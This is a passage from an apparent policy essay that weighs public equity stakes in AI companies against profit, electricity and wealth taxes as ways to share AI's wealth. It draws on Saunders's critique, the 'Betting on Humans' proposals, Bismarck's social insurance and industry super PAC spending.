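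Owning shares and taxing profits are very different for a company without profits. OpenAI would owe nothing under either tax rate, but investors valued it at $852 billion because they expected profits later. A government with shares could sell some at that price. It would also lose money on its shares if the investors were wrong, whereas a profits tax would bring in less money. Altman's preference for ownership and Sanders's decision to tax stock instead of profits both make more sense if they expect AI companies to become hugely profitable.

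Amodei was less attached to ownership. In a June essay, he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income, and named universal capital accounts as another option. But the findings in Sanders's bill quote Anthropic as proposing a sovereign wealth fund to influence the industry's behavior and spread AI's wealth more fairly, so the company is not opposed to public ownership.

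A tax on data centers' electricity would collect money from unprofitable companies too. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data center that ran all year would pay about $8.8 million. Thirty-nine such data centers would raise one dollar for each American. A higher rate would raise more, but customers would probably pay part of it, as they would with a digital services tax.

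Anton Leicht and Dean Ball reject both equity stakes and a universal basic income in "Betting on Humans," an essay Saunders calls the most careful work on the subject. Because nobody knows whether AI will end a large share of work or only rearrange it, they think the government should avoid policies that depend on either guess. They would raise the corporate income tax on all companies, stop the tax code from favoring machines over workers, and pay firms to hire and train young people. They also want AI companies to share their usage data so the government can see what is happening to jobs.

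Their reasoning is a strong argument against a fund that holds only AI companies' shares. The profits from AI might go to the developers, but competition could also drive down the price of AI and leave most of the gains with the businesses that use it. A general corporate tax would raise money in either case, while a public stake in the developers would pay well only if the developers kept the profits.

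Saunders thinks this is probably the most defensible set of policies on offer, but he doubts that people would rally behind it, because it would look like something experts had arranged for them. The CSAIP polling counts somewhat against him, since job and training policies did better there than ownership schemes. Neither Casar's tax nor Warren's has attracted the unusual coalition that public ownership did, perhaps because both are plainly taxes. Companies can welcome "a stake for the public" more easily than a bill for a specified amount.

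### A gift from the people who would pay

Saunders's main objection to the AI dividend is that the people who would pay for it are designing it. He argues that the New Deal lasted because workers won it through strikes, votes and the threat of something worse. He thinks a gift is weaker because the giver stays in charge and can take it back. Amodei's advice to other billionaires supports this reading. Like a company that accepts a mild rule to avoid a harsh one, he urged them to back a good version of AI taxation now because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

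Saunders then raises a counterexample to his own case. In the 1880s, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance to draw workers away from the socialists. Nobody had forced the terms on him, and the system lasted for a century. Saunders concludes that a concession from above can hold if the state is able and willing to enforce it against those who pay. He points out that Bismarck did not own the Krupp steelworks, whereas in the case of AI "Krupp is writing the pension plan".

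The comparison is useful, but whether a gift can be taken back depends on its form. OpenAI could cancel a yearly donation, but it could not easily recover shares the government already owned. In that respect, a transfer of 5 percent would be more secure than many taxes, which a later Congress can repeal. OpenAI would have influence through the terms it agreed to before the transfer, such as whether the shares carried votes and how many other companies had to join.

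The size of the gift also affects how many people would defend it. Bismarck's insurance and Alaska's dividend gave large numbers of people something they would notice losing. Few people would defend a payment of $6 a year, even if it were legally secure, so a later government could sell the stake or spend the money elsewhere without much protest.

Saunders also doubts that the people promising to share AI's wealth are sincere. He says that Altman lobbied to weaken the measurements of that wealth while promising to share it. He also recounts how Sanders asked Musk how he would fund a "universal high income" when he opposed a 5 percent tax on his own fortune of about $800 billion. That tax would raise $40 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI's 5 percent stake is worth. Musk may object to wealth taxes on principle, but then voters can't tell from his endorsement of checks who he thinks should pay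 for them.

Meanwhile, according to Saunders, the industry's investors had built super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, with budgets of about $100 million to elect candidates who oppose regulation. He expects those candidates to block any public stake. Sanders said it was hard to negotiate with the companies because their ability to spend against candidates was "a gun at our heads".

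This spending is a better guide than Altman's offer to how OpenAI's investors would react to a real bill. If OpenAI's owners believed that Congress might take half of the company, spending $100 million would be worth it to them even if it cut the chance by only 0.025 percentage points. The spending doesn't prove that Altman's offer was insincere, since a company doesn't control everything its investors do.

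Trump faces the same problem, because some of his donors are financing the opposition. Saunders thinks the political reward will go to the first politician willing to cross them. Sanders has little to lose by doing so, but a Republican senator who cosponsored a bill with a fixed percentage would risk campaign money.
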